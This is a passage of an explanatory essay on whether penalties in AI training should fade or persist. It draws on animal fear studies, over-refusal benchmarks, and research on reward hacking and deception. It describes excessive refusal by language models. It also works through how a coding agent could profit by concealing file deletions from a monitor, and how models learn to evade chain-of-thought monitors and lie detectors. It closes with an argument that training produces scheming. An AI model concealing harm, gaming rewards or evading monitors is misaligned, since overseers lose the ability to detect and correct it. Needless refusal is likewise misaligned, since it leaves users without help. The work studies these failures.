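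An ordinary prediction-error learner wouldn't recover like this, because correctly predicting the shock would keep its pecking down. Habituation is a more natural explanation, since responses to weak stimuli tend to decline the most. Or the birds may have overreacted to the first few shocks and then learned how mild they were. In either case, the pecking recovered because the shock came to matter less to the birds.

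Azrin and William Holz reviewed this research in a 1966 chapter on punishment. They advised against raising the intensity of a punishment gradually, since animals that start with weak shocks can learn to tolerate strong ones. In constrained learning, a program also raises the penalty gradually, but a simple artificial agent doesn't habituate, so it can't build up tolerance in this way.

People can also persist in a punished action without getting used to the punishment. In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2025), 267 people from 24 countries played an online game in which they clicked on two planets to trade. Each click had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. Later in the game, clicks on one planet also attracted pirate ships, which stole points six seconds after they appeared, while clicks on the other attracted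 only harmless ships.

For half of the players, a click on the dangerous planet attracted pirates 40% of the time, and each attack took 10% of the player's points. For the others, the chance was 10% and the loss was 40%. In both groups, a click earned the player 50 points and lost them 4% of their total, on average. Leaving aside a shield that players could sometimes buy, clicking on the dangerous planet therefore lost more than it earned for anyone with more than 1,250 points.

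After three rounds with pirates, the researchers explained which planet attracted them and checked that every player had understood. The players then had one more round. They fell into three groups:

| Group | Players | Learned to avoid the planet from the attacks | Avoided it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| Unaware | 126 | No | Yes |
| Compulsive | 71 | No | Not to any great extent |

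The punishment still registered with all three groups, who disliked the attacks about equally and learned which type of ship was dangerous. The unaware players had failed to connect the pirates with their own clicks, and an explanation corrected this. The compulsive players changed their beliefs somewhat after the explanation, but they still partly blamed the safe planet, and what they did learn had little effect on the strategy they thought best. They could accurately report what they had clicked on and defended it as the way to earn the most points, so they weren't acting out of habit.

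Players didn't always learn from surprising attacks. Those who faced rare, severe attacks were less likely to learn to avoid the planet than those who faced frequent, mild ones, although the average loss was the same. Rare attacks are harder to predict, but they give a player fewer chances to work out what causes them.

The differences between people were fairly stable, and most of the 128 players who returned six months later fell into the same group as before. The game involved only points and a possible bonus of £10, so people might behave differently when more is at stake. Still, the results from Zeng and colleagues suggest that a penalty has not necessarily worn off when an agent repeats a punished action. The agent may have attributed the penalty to the wrong action. In that case, a penalty that never faded would keep lowering the value of a harmless action.

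### What this means for designers

The recordings offer limited support for an exemption. The signals with the best evidence for driving fear learning shrink as the animal learns to predict the punishment. Other signals persist, but serotonin's link to prediction is uncertain, and so is the role of the white-noise response in learning. Nobody has yet found a signal that clearly stays at full strength for a well-predicted punishment and also keeps adding to the animal's fear.

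If brains had no aversive signal that prediction does not cancel, that would be weak evidence against building one into an agent. Brains evolved in animals that may not survive a single encounter with a predator and can't store a perfect record of past dangers to train on every night. A designer can give an agent such a record and let it make thousands of fatal mistakes in a simulator. These differences also mean that a mechanism found in brains may be useless in a machine.

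The experiments also don't reproduce the situations in which artificial penalties fail. None of the mice spent months learning unrelated tasks after their last shock, so designers can't use these results to work out how to keep a neural network from forgetting. None of the animals learned by comparing each attempt at a task with the average of several attempts, so the results have no bearing on how penalties cancel out in group-relative training.

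The punishments also differ in kind. A shock hurts the mouse itself, whereas the agent's penalty is a number that a designer chose to represent harm to the user, such as a deleted file. A mouse's own experience is good evidence that a charging monster is harmless, but if a coding agent deletes files and receives no penalty, the monitor may have missed the damage. This is a reason for the agent to lower its estimate of harm more slowly than a mouse would, regardless of what the recordings show about dopamine.

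The brain research is more useful as a source of designs to test. One is an estimate of harm that rises quickly and falls slowly. In another, which the monster experiment suggests, the agent keeps its estimate of a threat while a different part of it decides whether to act despite the threat. A designer could then make the agent bolder without teaching it that the harm had become less serious.

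## Do lasting penalties produce caution or excessive avoidance?

*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* offers the most direct comparison of lasting and fading fear. It tests a design that separates an agent's estimate of a threat from how much that estimate influences its choices. Fear always had the same influence in some agents, but in one it lost influence as the world became more predictable.

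### Two learners and a weight

Each agent contains two learners. One is an ordinary Q-learner, which predicts rewards and penalties together. The other learns only about penalties. It predicts the total penalty $V_p(s)$ that will follow from a situation, counted as a positive number, and pushes the agent toward actions that lead away from danger. The agent scores each action as follows and then chooses by softmax:

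$$\text{score}(s,a)=\begin{cases}(1-\omega)\,Q(s,a)+\omega\,V_p(s) & \text{if } a \text{ leads away from danger}\\ (1-\omega)\,Q(s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The weight $\omega$, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of fear. Suppose the coding agent expects eight points of reward and five points of penalties from entering a folder, and nothing from backing away. Entering then has a net value of three. The penalties count twice, once in this net value and again as fear. At a weight of 0.1, entering scores 2.7 and backing away scores 0.5, so the agent usually enters. At a weight of 0.5, the scores are 1.5 and 2.5, so it usually backs away.

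Both learners learn by prediction error, so neither exempts penalties from the usual rule. With a fixed weight, however, a penalty keeps its extra influence as fear even after the agent fully expects it. The flexible agent sets its weight from a running average of surprise, $\Omega$:

$$\Omega \leftarrow \Omega + m\,\big(|\delta| - \Omega\big), \qquad \omega = \min(g\,\Omega,\ 1)$$

Here $|\delta|$ is the size of the Q-learner's latest prediction error, whether good or bad. In the main simulation the average moved 6% of the way toward each new error ($m = 0.06$), and the scaling factor $g$ was 6.5. A long run of errors of 0.1 points would bring the weight to 0.65, and 50 updates without any error would then cut it by 95%. In a perfectly predictable world the fear loses all its influence and only the ordinary value of the penalty remains, whereas an exempt penalty would keep registering even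 when fully expected.

### What the simulations found

In the first test, agents crossed a grid from one corner to a one-point reward in the opposite corner. Some squares carried a penalty of a tenth of a point, and one move in ten went in an unintended direction. Each agent practiced for 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results of ten runs. They measured safety by total pain and efficiency by total steps.

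The agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 was safer than the one with 0.1 but needed more steps. With a fixed weight of 0.9, the agent did badly on both safety and speed, because it neglected the reward and each episode ended only when the agent reached it. The agent with a flexible weight suffered almost as little pain as the one fixed at 0.5 and took far fewer steps. Its weight settled at 0.42 because the agent could never fully predict the stray moves.

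That final weight is close to 0.5, so it is hard to tell how much the agent gained from being able to change it. Comparing it with a fixed weight of 0.42 would have helped. The researchers also searched for the best settings of the flexible rule in each environment, but used three round numbers for the fixed weights. They claim only that some settings improve the balance between safety and efficiency.

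The fear learner had another advantage over an ordinary agent: it had already practiced in the same grid with penalties only, to learn which moves lead away from pain. This practice stands in for the instincts that evolution gives an animal, and the pain totals don't include it. A designer would have to supply the same knowledge in some other way.

The clearest case of excessive avoidance comes from a T-shaped maze with a reward of 0.1 in the left arm and 1 in the right. Even the safest path to the right arm incurred at least half a point of pain. Because the agents discounted later rewards, the right arm was only slightly better, and an ordinary Q-learner visited the two about equally often. As the fixed weight on fear increased, the agents went right less often, so they never learned how valuable the squares leading to the larger reward were. The experiment used only fixed weights, so it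 doesn't show that an agent with a flexible weight would have found the larger reward.

They also see a benefit in the same behavior. An agent that turns down a large reward because it would have to get hurt first is limiting its losses, which might be wise if the damage were permanent. The maze alone doesn't determine whether going left is caution or excessive avoidance, because that depends on what the half point of pain stands for.

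Too much fear can increase harm. In a third environment, three routes to the reward differed in how painful they were. Raising the fixed weight to 0.7 made the agents safer, but above that they could suffer more pain and take more steps. They tried to stay on the painless squares and wandered there for so long that stray moves kept taking them into painful ones.

### A test with people

The researchers then tested whether fear faded in 28 healthy adults. In virtual reality, a jellyfish of one of four colors appeared, and the person either touched it or pulled their hand back. For two colors, the right response prevented an electric shock 80% of the time, and the wrong one led to a shock 80% of the time. For the first 120 trials, the other two colors carried a 50% chance of a shock whatever the person did. After that, they followed the same rule as the first two.

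If fear increases with uncertainty, people should at first pull back too often and be slow to touch the jellyfish, and both tendencies should weaken once all four colors become controllable. Participants received about 89 shocks in 240 trials, compared with an expected 66 for someone who always knew the right response and 120 for someone guessing, so they clearly learned the task.

Direct measures of choices and reaction times showed no significant sign of the predicted change. The support for it comes from model fitting, where a model with a flexible weight explained the choices better than one with a fixed weight, both with and without reaction times in the analysis.

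This evidence is fairly weak. Uncertainty only fell during the experiment, so anything else that declined with time, such as nervousness about the equipment, could be mistaken for a fading weight. The researchers say a stricter test would also make some colors less predictable in the second half. They also accept that an ordinary learner with a greater sensitivity to punishment might behave similarly, so the results don't establish that people have a separate fear learner.

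Surprise is also an unreliable measure of danger. A cliff is predictable, so the flexible agent would lose its extra caution around one. A rare disaster causes a large prediction error when it happens, but the running average of errors then falls during the long quiet period before the next. A weight based on surprise would make the coding agent more cautious in an unfamiliar project, but would add almost no caution in a familiar one where a single command could still destroy everything.

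### Why avoidance protects a mistake

The maze is an example of a more general problem that Denrell and March (2001) named the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. A learner that avoids whatever has gone badly gets no more information about it, so it corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the idea to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on one again, even a cold one.

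In this example, the coding agent earns one point for working around a user's folder and nothing for declining the job. It has learned both values correctly when the monitor makes a single mistake. The table shows what happens next with a learning rate of 0.5 and a softmax temperature of 1.

| Monitor's mistake | New value of working around the folder | Chance of doing so in the next job | Average wait until the next try |
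|---|---|---|---|
| Undeserved bonus of 10 points | 6 | 99.8% | 1 job |
| False penalty of 10 points | −4 | 1.8% | 56 jobs |
| False penalty of 20 points | −9 | 0.01% | About 8,100 jobs |

The bonus and the ten-point penalty are errors of the same size, but the agent corrects the bonus almost at once. After the false penalty, the first new attempt closes only half the gap, raising the value from −4 to −1.5, and the agent then has to wait again. Doubling the penalty makes the wait about 146 times as long. An agent that always picked the highest-valued action would never return to the folder.

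All of this happens in an ordinary learner with no lasting penalty. A fixed weight on fear would lengthen the wait further, and a rule that learns only from bad surprises would make the mistake permanent. Forgetting has a use here because it weakens false penalties along with true ones, while a danger buffer that never discards an example preserves both.

A learner can come to undervalue an option without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes a learner that tries an option twice, then tries it ten more times if the average result is positive and only once more if it isn't. Suppose the option's true average is zero, with a standard deviation of one. A learner whose first two results average +1 will end up with an average estimate of about 0.17, because ten new results dilute its early luck. A learner that starts at −1 gets only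 one new result and ends up at −0.67 on average. Across all possible starts, the final estimate averages −0.14, and 59% of learners finish below zero.

More experience removes this bias in the long run. A learner that correctly accounts for sample size has no bias on average. But Denrell proves that, under standard assumptions, most such learners still end up too pessimistic when good early results lead to more sampling, while a few overly optimistic learners balance out the average.

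Denrell and March point out that slower or less precise learning reduces the effect, because the learner doesn't give up so quickly. But it also persists longer with options that are bad. An agent that has just deleted someone's files would therefore delete more of them before it stopped.

### When people keep avoiding

Experiments with people show the same mechanism. In *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs* (Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009), volunteers learned that a signal meant an electric shock and that pressing a button would prevent it. The researchers then stopped the shocks but let one group keep pressing the button, so that group could credit their own action for the absence of shocks. When the researchers later took the button away, that group still expected a shock and still sweated at the signal, whereas people who had gone without the button had largely lost their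 fear.

Avoidance can also maintain a fear that was false from the start. van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues (2022), in *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs*, tested 68 students with a harmless signal. The belief that it was dangerous persisted in those who could protect themselves from it and declined in those who couldn't. When the researchers combined these results with two earlier studies, for a total of 213 people, the belief had grown stronger in about a quarter of those who used the protection and in almost nobody else.

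*Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* (2018) compared actions that made a threat impossible with actions that only made it milder. People who made the threat impossible didn't unlearn their fear, while many who made it milder did, although results varied from person to person. This suggests that an agent might learn more from careful contact with a suspected danger than from avoiding it completely. For example, the coding agent could work on a copy of the folder, where a deletion would still show up but do no damage.

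Avoidance may return even after fear declines. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (Vervliet and Indekeu, 2015) reports two experiments with 20 people each. Participants learned to cancel a shock by clicking a button when a lamp turned blue. The researchers then stopped the shocks and prevented clicking until participants rated the blue lamp as much less dangerous. As soon as clicking was possible again, many participants resumed it. When the researchers prevented it again, danger ratings rose above their level before the clicking resumed, but sweat responses showed no matching rise.

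Clicking had no downside for these participants, so they had little reason to stop. It may also have been rewarding in itself. In *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* (Fisher and Urcelay, 2024), people saw a colored square each time they avoided an unpleasant image or noise. In four of five experiments, they later made more avoidance responses when those responses produced the square, even though nothing unpleasant happened any more. Similarly, if a designer rewards an agent for every cautious act, the agent could end up being cautious for the sake of the reward.

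Some lasting fears are reasonable, however. In *Persistent defensive reactivity during extensive avoidance training*, Franke, Melzig and Benke (2024) trained 24 people with two shapes that signaled a shock, each shown 30 times. Pressing a button at the right moment canceled the shock, but only 80% of the time. The researchers measured fear by how hard people blinked at a sudden burst of noise. The stronger blinking before the button press faded within a couple of trials, but blinks stayed strong to the end of training in the period after the press, while people waited to see whether it had worked.

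The participants still had reason to be afraid, because a one-in-five chance of a shock remained each time. The researchers then visibly unplugged the electrode for one of the shapes. All but one person stopped pressing the button for that shape, and their extra blinking disappeared after two more presentations. Their fear had lasted through 30 rounds of practice, but it faded quickly once they had clear information that the danger was over.

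It is also uncertain how much a history of avoidance matters once the avoidance has stopped. Earlier experiments with rats on a safe platform found more lasting fear after longer training, but *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* found no such effect. It also cites evidence that safety behaviors can make patients more willing to undergo exposure treatment, in which they face what they fear. Results in humans are most consistent for people who can keep avoiding the threat while they are supposed to be learning that it has gone.

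### Harmless requests that language models refuse

A language model avoids danger mainly by refusing. Developers want it to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but a model that has learned to refuse too broadly may also refuse students and doctors.

*RefusalBench* measures both caution and excessive avoidance by testing how often models refuse dangerous and harmless requests about biological research. Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous requests, but the share of harmless requests they refused ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. A model can therefore reliably refuse dangerous requests without refusing most harmless ones, and a high refusal rate is a poor measure of safety on its own.

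More capable models aren't always better calibrated. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (2026) found that large models such as GPT-5 and Llama-4 (both 2025) refused acceptable health questions more often than smaller models did, which it calls "safety-pessimism". Models built for medicine often had the opposite fault and gave up safety to be more useful.

Neither benchmark compares two copies of a model, one trained with a lasting penalty and the other with a fading one. The differences could also come from the training examples or from separate filters that block a request before the model answers. So these figures show that excessive avoidance is common in language models, but not that lasting penalties cause it.

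Group-relative training can create its own hot stove effect. If a model refuses a harmless request 91% of the time, 47% of groups of eight rollouts will contain only refusals, leaving the trainer no helpful answer to reward in those groups.

There is some evidence that models can refuse less without becoming more harmful. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes an older test of 450 prompts, which pairs unsafe requests with similar-looking harmless ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The test penalizes models for refusing the harmless requests and for answering the unsafe ones. The lab now lists it as saturated, which generally means that the best models score too well for it to distinguish them. But success on a well-known test may not carry over to unfamiliar requests, as the wide range of results in biology suggests.

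The adjustable penalty in Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than fixed penalties did. That comparison used a small model from 2023, but it comes closer to testing the penalty itself than a comparison between different companies' models can.

### When lost reward is an acceptable price

Those who favor lasting penalties can accept that their agents will miss some rewards. Learning from experience means making mistakes, and Mahajan and Seymour point out that some mistakes end all further learning. An animal that avoids a safe cave loses a place to sleep, but one that enters a dangerous cave may die. An absolute limit makes sense for harms that could be fatal.

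For harms that can be traded against reward, a simple calculation shows when an agent should test an old penalty. Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is still real, $H$ the harm if it is, $b$ the extra reward per job if it isn't, and $N$ the number of jobs to come. If a single test would settle the question, it is worth making when

$$(1-p)\,b\,N > p\,H$$

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger is real, and the agent could gain one point in each of 1,000 future jobs. The left side is 990. If the user has a backup and a deletion loses ten points, the right side is 0.1, so the agent should clearly run the test. If the folder holds the only copy of years of research, worth 100,000 points, the right side is 1,000, so the agent should stay away even though the penalty is almost certainly out of date.

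One harmless test seldom shows that an action is safe. If an action causes a disaster once in 1,000 attempts, an agent needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. A long safe record is therefore weak evidence about rare harms, and an agent that relaxes after 50 jobs without incident does so too early. For frequent, minor harms, a few attempts provide good evidence and do little damage.

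It also matters whether anyone other than the agent can discover that a penalty is false. A designer can inspect the old penalties, run the suspect action in a simulator and withdraw any penalty that proves false. The penalty could then persist through the agent's own experience and still be open to correction, much as the volunteers' fear disappeared when they saw the researcher unplug the electrode. Without such a check, the case for a lasting penalty depends heavily on how rarely the monitor raises false alarms, since each one becomes a permanent restriction.

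The argument from irreversible harm also depends on avoidance being safe. Avoidance is often safe for the coding agent, because declining a job leaves the files unchanged. But other agents can cause harm by not acting. A model that refuses to describe the symptoms of an overdose avoids one kind of penalty, but the person asking may need the answer to decide whether to call an ambulance. A penalty alone can teach an agent to do nothing, as it did in the theorem-proving task.

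## Do lasting penalties teach agents to hide harmful behaviour?

The agent receives a penalty only when the monitor detects the harm. In the example so far, the coding agent has chosen between deleting the user's folder and leaving it alone, but a capable agent may also be able to delete the folder and hide the deletion.

### When concealment pays

Suppose the agent gains four points by deleting the folder rather than leaving it alone, and loses ten each time the monitor detects a deletion. The monitor detects 80% of open deletions but only 20% of concealed ones, and the agent loses one point to the extra work of concealing a deletion. On average, an open deletion is then worth 4 − 0.8 × 10 = −4 points, a concealed one is worth 4 − 1 − 0.2 × 10 = 1 point, and leaving the folder alone is worth zero.

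The agent scores highest by deleting the folder and hiding the deletion, and it learns this by predicting penalties correctly. A hidden deletion earns three points if it goes unnoticed and loses seven if it is noticed. The agent predicts one point, which differs from both results, but the errors cancel on average, so it has nothing left to learn.

| Penalty | Open deletion | Concealed deletion | Leaving the folder alone | Best choice |
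|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0 | Open deletion |
| 10 | −4 | 1 | 0 | Concealed deletion |
| 20 | −12 | −1 | 0 | Leaving it alone |

The agent does best by concealing its deletions once the penalty exceeds about 1.7 points, and by not deleting once it exceeds 15. If the monitor never detects concealed deletions, they are worth three points whatever the penalty, so no penalty will stop them.

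The designer may not notice the problem, because the penalty reduces detected deletions much more than actual ones. If the agent chooses by softmax at a temperature of 1, a ten-point penalty lowers the share of jobs in which it deletes the folder from 99% to 73%, a drop of about one quarter. The share in which the monitor detects a deletion falls from 63% to 15%, a drop of about three quarters.

Constrained learning has the same weakness, because its program can count only the harm that the monitor detects. With a budget of 10%, the penalty in this example rises to about 15 points and stops there, although the agent still deletes the folder in half of all jobs. If the monitor could not detect concealed deletions at all, the penalty would settle at about 3.6 points and the agent would delete the folder in 96% of jobs, while the program recorded that harm was within the limit.

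### What persistence adds

An agent's incentive to hide harm comes from the size of the penalty and the chance of detection. Lasting penalties don't create this incentive, because an ordinary learner that fully expects the penalty has it too. But lasting penalties can affect whether an agent starts or stops hiding harm.

A lasting penalty keeps pushing the agent to change its behaviour. In group-relative training, an ordinary penalty cancels out when every rollout deletes the folder openly, so the agent has no reason to try restraint or concealment. A constant penalty, such as the veto in the dementia-care experiment, keeps making open deletion less likely, so the agent must do something else more often. If it ever tries concealment, it will usually earn three points, whereas restraint earns none.

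A danger buffer stores only the catastrophes that someone has recognized, so if an agent hid its deletions successfully, they would probably end up among the safe examples. The fear model would then learn that concealed deletion is safe, and keeping every old catastrophe in the buffer would not correct the mistake.

Some lasting penalties would, however, discourage concealment as long as the monitor occasionally detects it. If an agent learns from bad surprises and ignores good ones, with a learning rate of 0.5, the first detected concealment raises its predicted penalty to at least five points. The agent then expects concealed deletion to lose it at least two points, so it stops. An agent that learns three times as fast from bad surprises as from good ones would value concealed deletion at about −1.3, so it would also prefer to leave the folder alone. An ordinary learner facing the same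 monitor keeps hiding. Neither cautious agent would change its behavior if concealment always worked.

### Training against lie detectors

In practice, penalties have taught a language model to hide cheating. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested a monitor that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. They penalized the model when that text revealed a plan for reward hacking (earning reward through a loophole without doing the intended task). Much of the cheating continued, but the model's reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. The penalty had made one of the designers' best sources of evidence about the model's behaviour less reliable.

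In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied which conditions lead to honesty and which to concealment. They built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question about it, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI-powered app whether anything unusual has happened, and the background mentions that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

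The researchers used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. They then scored the other answers, giving two points for a lie the detector missed, one for the truth, and minus one for a lie it caught. The extra point for a missed lie represents human raters' preference for pleasant falsehoods that they don't recognize as false. The researchers used these scores to train several models, mainly one with eight billion parameters.

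Models trained with GRPO gave mostly deceptive answers even when the detector caught as many as 70% of the lies in the original examples. At that rate, lying should score worse than honesty on average. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a lie earns an average of $2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$ points, which exceeds the one point for honesty only when $t$ is less than a third. But some lies are much less likely to be caught than others, and a model that tries many answers can find those lies.

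The table gives results for three trained models.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the original examples | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of paired answers, so the model never tries out its own answers during training. Models trained this way lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave think this is because the models had little chance to discover which lies would escape detection.

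The results also depended on how strongly training kept the model close to its earlier behavior. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak constraint led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. At a 90% detection rate, the strength of the constraint made much less difference.

Some models ended up honest even though an undetected lie always earned more reward than the truth. A monitor that misses some lies can therefore still produce an honest model if the model seldom finds those lies. But these models had already been trained to be honest, and all the results come from one artificial dataset. There was no clear trend with model size, and none of the models was large. A more capable model might need fewer examples to find the lies a monitor misses.

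### Weak penalties, strong penalties and flawed monitors

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, varied both the penalty and the monitor. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on tasks with loopholes that it found without prompting. In the main task, solving programming problems, the model could pass by interfering with the tests. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times. Because they had correct labels for every answer, they could count the cheating their monitors missed.

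The first experiments used two realistic monitors, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) and a judge (a larger language model that reads the model's answers). When either monitor applied an ordinary penalty, most runs still ended with the model cheating.

The researchers then simulated monitors by reversing some of the correct labels at random. A cheating answer earned 3.5 points, and the standard penalty for a flagged answer was three. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating is worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt is worth about 1.25, even though it succeeds only 35% of the time and sometimes draws a false penalty. Random mistakes also give the model no pattern to exploit. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented cheating at least as well as realistic monitors that were equally or more accurate before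 training.

A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how likely it is to catch the agent later. In the concealment example, the designer would measure a detection rate of 80%, but the agent would learn to act in ways that the monitor detects only 20% of the time.

Testing the finished model with a different monitor only partly solves this problem. When the accuracy of the judge used in training had fallen by 43%, the accuracy of three judges the model had never trained against had fallen by 30% to 34% on the same answers. This weakens the evidence for the veto in the dementia-care experiment, where a judge from a different model family confirmed the drop in violations.

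Wong and colleagues also varied the weight of the penalty, how readily the monitor raised an alarm, and whether the penalty grew with the monitor's suspicion. They summarized these differences as the size of the penalties relative to the other rewards at the start of training. Fewer runs ended in cheating when the penalties were relatively larger (a correlation of −0.65). Light, infrequent penalties failed completely, and the model cheated and incurred the penalties.

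When the monitor was a probe, stronger penalties tended to go with larger changes in the model's internal activity that made the probe less accurate, though the link was weak (a correlation of −0.24). At the highest penalty weight, with penalties that grew with the monitor's suspicion score, 40% of runs broke down and the model gave almost no correct answers. So the penalty has to outweigh the benefit of cheating, but if it becomes the main part of the reward, training mostly teaches the model to avoid the monitor's penalties.

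The researchers also tried screening, in which the trainer drops suspicious answers from the training data instead of penalizing them. Screening removed the changes that made the probe less accurate, although the model could still cheat in ways the probe had never recognized. Screening did not help when the monitor was a judge.

Making honest work easier can also reduce cheating. Without a monitor, all runs on hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on easier ones. In a medical task, the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Combining easier questions, a more sensitive alarm and a better judge reduced this agreement to the rate of a model trained without the loophole.

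None of these experiments varies persistence alone. Making a penalty heavier doesn't make it last, since even a very heavy penalty can cancel out within a group. A fair test would train two copies of a model with the same monitor and equal initial penalties, keeping the penalty constant for one copy and letting it cancel as usual for the other. Researchers would then count harm using labels that don't depend on the monitor. No published study appears to have done this, so the effect of persistence on concealment can only be inferred from experiments on other features of penalties.

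Evidence from the largest models is more about what they can do than what penalties have taught them. OpenAI's safety overview for its September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, states that such models could evade monitors that read their reasoning. This finding comes largely from tests that told the model to evade the monitors. Overall, the model was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. The system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in a November 2026 review, states that this model was even better at evading such monitors in some tests.

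A model that can hide its reasoning when asked may not tend to do so unasked, but greater ability makes concealment easier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Learning not to get caught

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that choosing better penalty values won't solve the problem. Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Under such a reward, a penalty for stealing amounts to a penalty for getting caught stealing.

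The argument is that an agent can learn a rule only by sometimes breaking it, and no monitor catches every violation. Because the agent sometimes benefits from breaking a rule, training consistently supports "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" and only inconsistently supports "follow the rules." Over time, the agent will come to want to break rules when it can get away with it. Byrnes expects a capable enough agent to become a schemer, which cooperates while looking for opportunities to do serious harm unobserved.

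The Rescorla-Wagner rule shows how this could happen. Suppose that every deletion so far has happened with activity logging on, and has earned the agent a ten-point penalty. Deletion and logging always occur together, so if they are equally salient, the agent attributes five points of the penalty to each. When logging is off, it still expects a five-point penalty for deletion, which outweighs the four-point gain, so it leaves the folder alone.

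Suppose the agent happens to delete a folder with logging off, and no penalty follows. With a learning rate of 0.5, the penalty it attributes to deletion itself falls to 2.5 points, so it expects to gain 1.5 points from unlogged deletion. After enough experience of both cases, the agent attributes all ten points to logging and none to deletion.

In this example, an agent that stopped learning early would keep a useful dislike of deletion, whereas further training teaches it exactly which deletions the monitor misses. In a later post, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes discusses the more general idea that continued training can fit an agent's desires too closely to the errors in its reward. Pausing that training might help, but Byrnes thinks that switching it off entirely at a fixed time would be too crude. If this worry is right, a lasting penalty could be harmful when the monitor has gaps,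 because it keeps teaching the agent when it will be caught.

Developers could set up honeypots, which are fake opportunities to do harm unobserved, and penalize the agent whenever it takes one. Byrnes argues that the agent would learn to recognize honeypots, though an optimist might expect it to come to dislike sneakiness itself. Byrnes compares the agent to a prisoner whom guards have caught and harshly punished after several escape attempts. The punishments taught the prisoner which attempts fail but didn't remove the wish to be free, so if a riot later leaves the prison unguarded and the door open, the prisoner will leave.

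The prisoner analogy is persuasive for an agent that already wants what the penalty forbids. A prisoner has strong reasons to want freedom that are unrelated to the guards, but a coding agent may want to delete files only where that helps it finish a job. An early penalty might then prevent the habit from forming. Byrnes would answer that every undetected success rewards the agent for deleting files and so creates the desire to do it.

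Another reply is that today's language models don't seem to have the goal of escaping or seizing power, despite extensive training on imperfect rewards. Byrnes accepts that these models are different, since most of their abilities and habits come from imitating human text. His argument is mainly about future brain-like systems, and applies to language models only if reinforcement learning becomes the main source of their competence. The honest models in Cundy and Gleave's experiments fit this distinction, since training that kept them very close to an honest starting point could keep them truthful even when undetected lies earned more reward.

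In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes also argues that good conduct need not spread from observed situations to unobserved ones, because an agent that benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations has no automatic reason to cooperate in the other 5%. People often cooperate in those situations too, which Byrnes attributes to rewards that depend on thoughts as well as actions. For example, someone who imagines an admired friend watching can feel pride or shame while alone.

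A designer might try to copy this by rewarding an agent for its thoughts, but nobody yet knows how to do so reliably. When Baker and colleagues penalized a model's written thoughts, the thoughts became misleading. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, probes became less accurate when the trainers penalized the model for what the probes detected.

### Making honesty pay

If penalties can make concealment worthwhile, treating honesty more leniently might reverse the effect. *A Punitive Environment Fosters Children's Dishonesty* (2011) suggests that harsh punishment encourages lying. Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee compared 84 three- and four-year-olds at two schools in West Africa, only one of which routinely used physical punishment. An experimenter told each child not to look at a toy and then left the room. Most children at both schools peeked, but those at the punitive school were more likely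 to lie about it. They were also better at keeping up the lie when the experimenter asked further questions.

The researchers did not assign children to the schools, so differences between the families may explain part of the result. The study also compares harsh with mild discipline and does not isolate the effect of how long the punishment lasted. But the children's greater skill at lying suggests that practice may make concealment easier, which a one-time calculation leaves out. If the coding agent became so practiced that concealment took no extra work and only 10% of concealed deletions were discovered, the penalty needed to restrain it would rise from 15 points to 40.

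A standard legal remedy is to punish people less if they report themselves. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that offenders will report themselves if the sanction for doing so is about equal to the sanction they could expect on average by staying silent, and that this does not weaken deterrence. The authorities also save the effort of finding them.

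For the coding agent, a concealed deletion is worth one point. If the penalty for a reported deletion is slightly less than three points, reporting is worth slightly more than one, so the agent will report every deletion but keep deleting. To stop it, the penalty for a reported deletion must exceed four points, and the agent will choose that over concealment only if concealment is worth even less. This again requires a full penalty above 15 points. Self-reporting therefore gives the designer accurate information about harm but doesn't lower the full penalty needed to prevent it.

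In 2025 OpenAI introduced a method that goes further by removing the penalty for confessing. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that after a model completes a task, the trainer asks for a second response that lists what the task required and whether the model complied. A judge rewards this confession only for honesty. A model that cheated keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and can earn more by admitting it.

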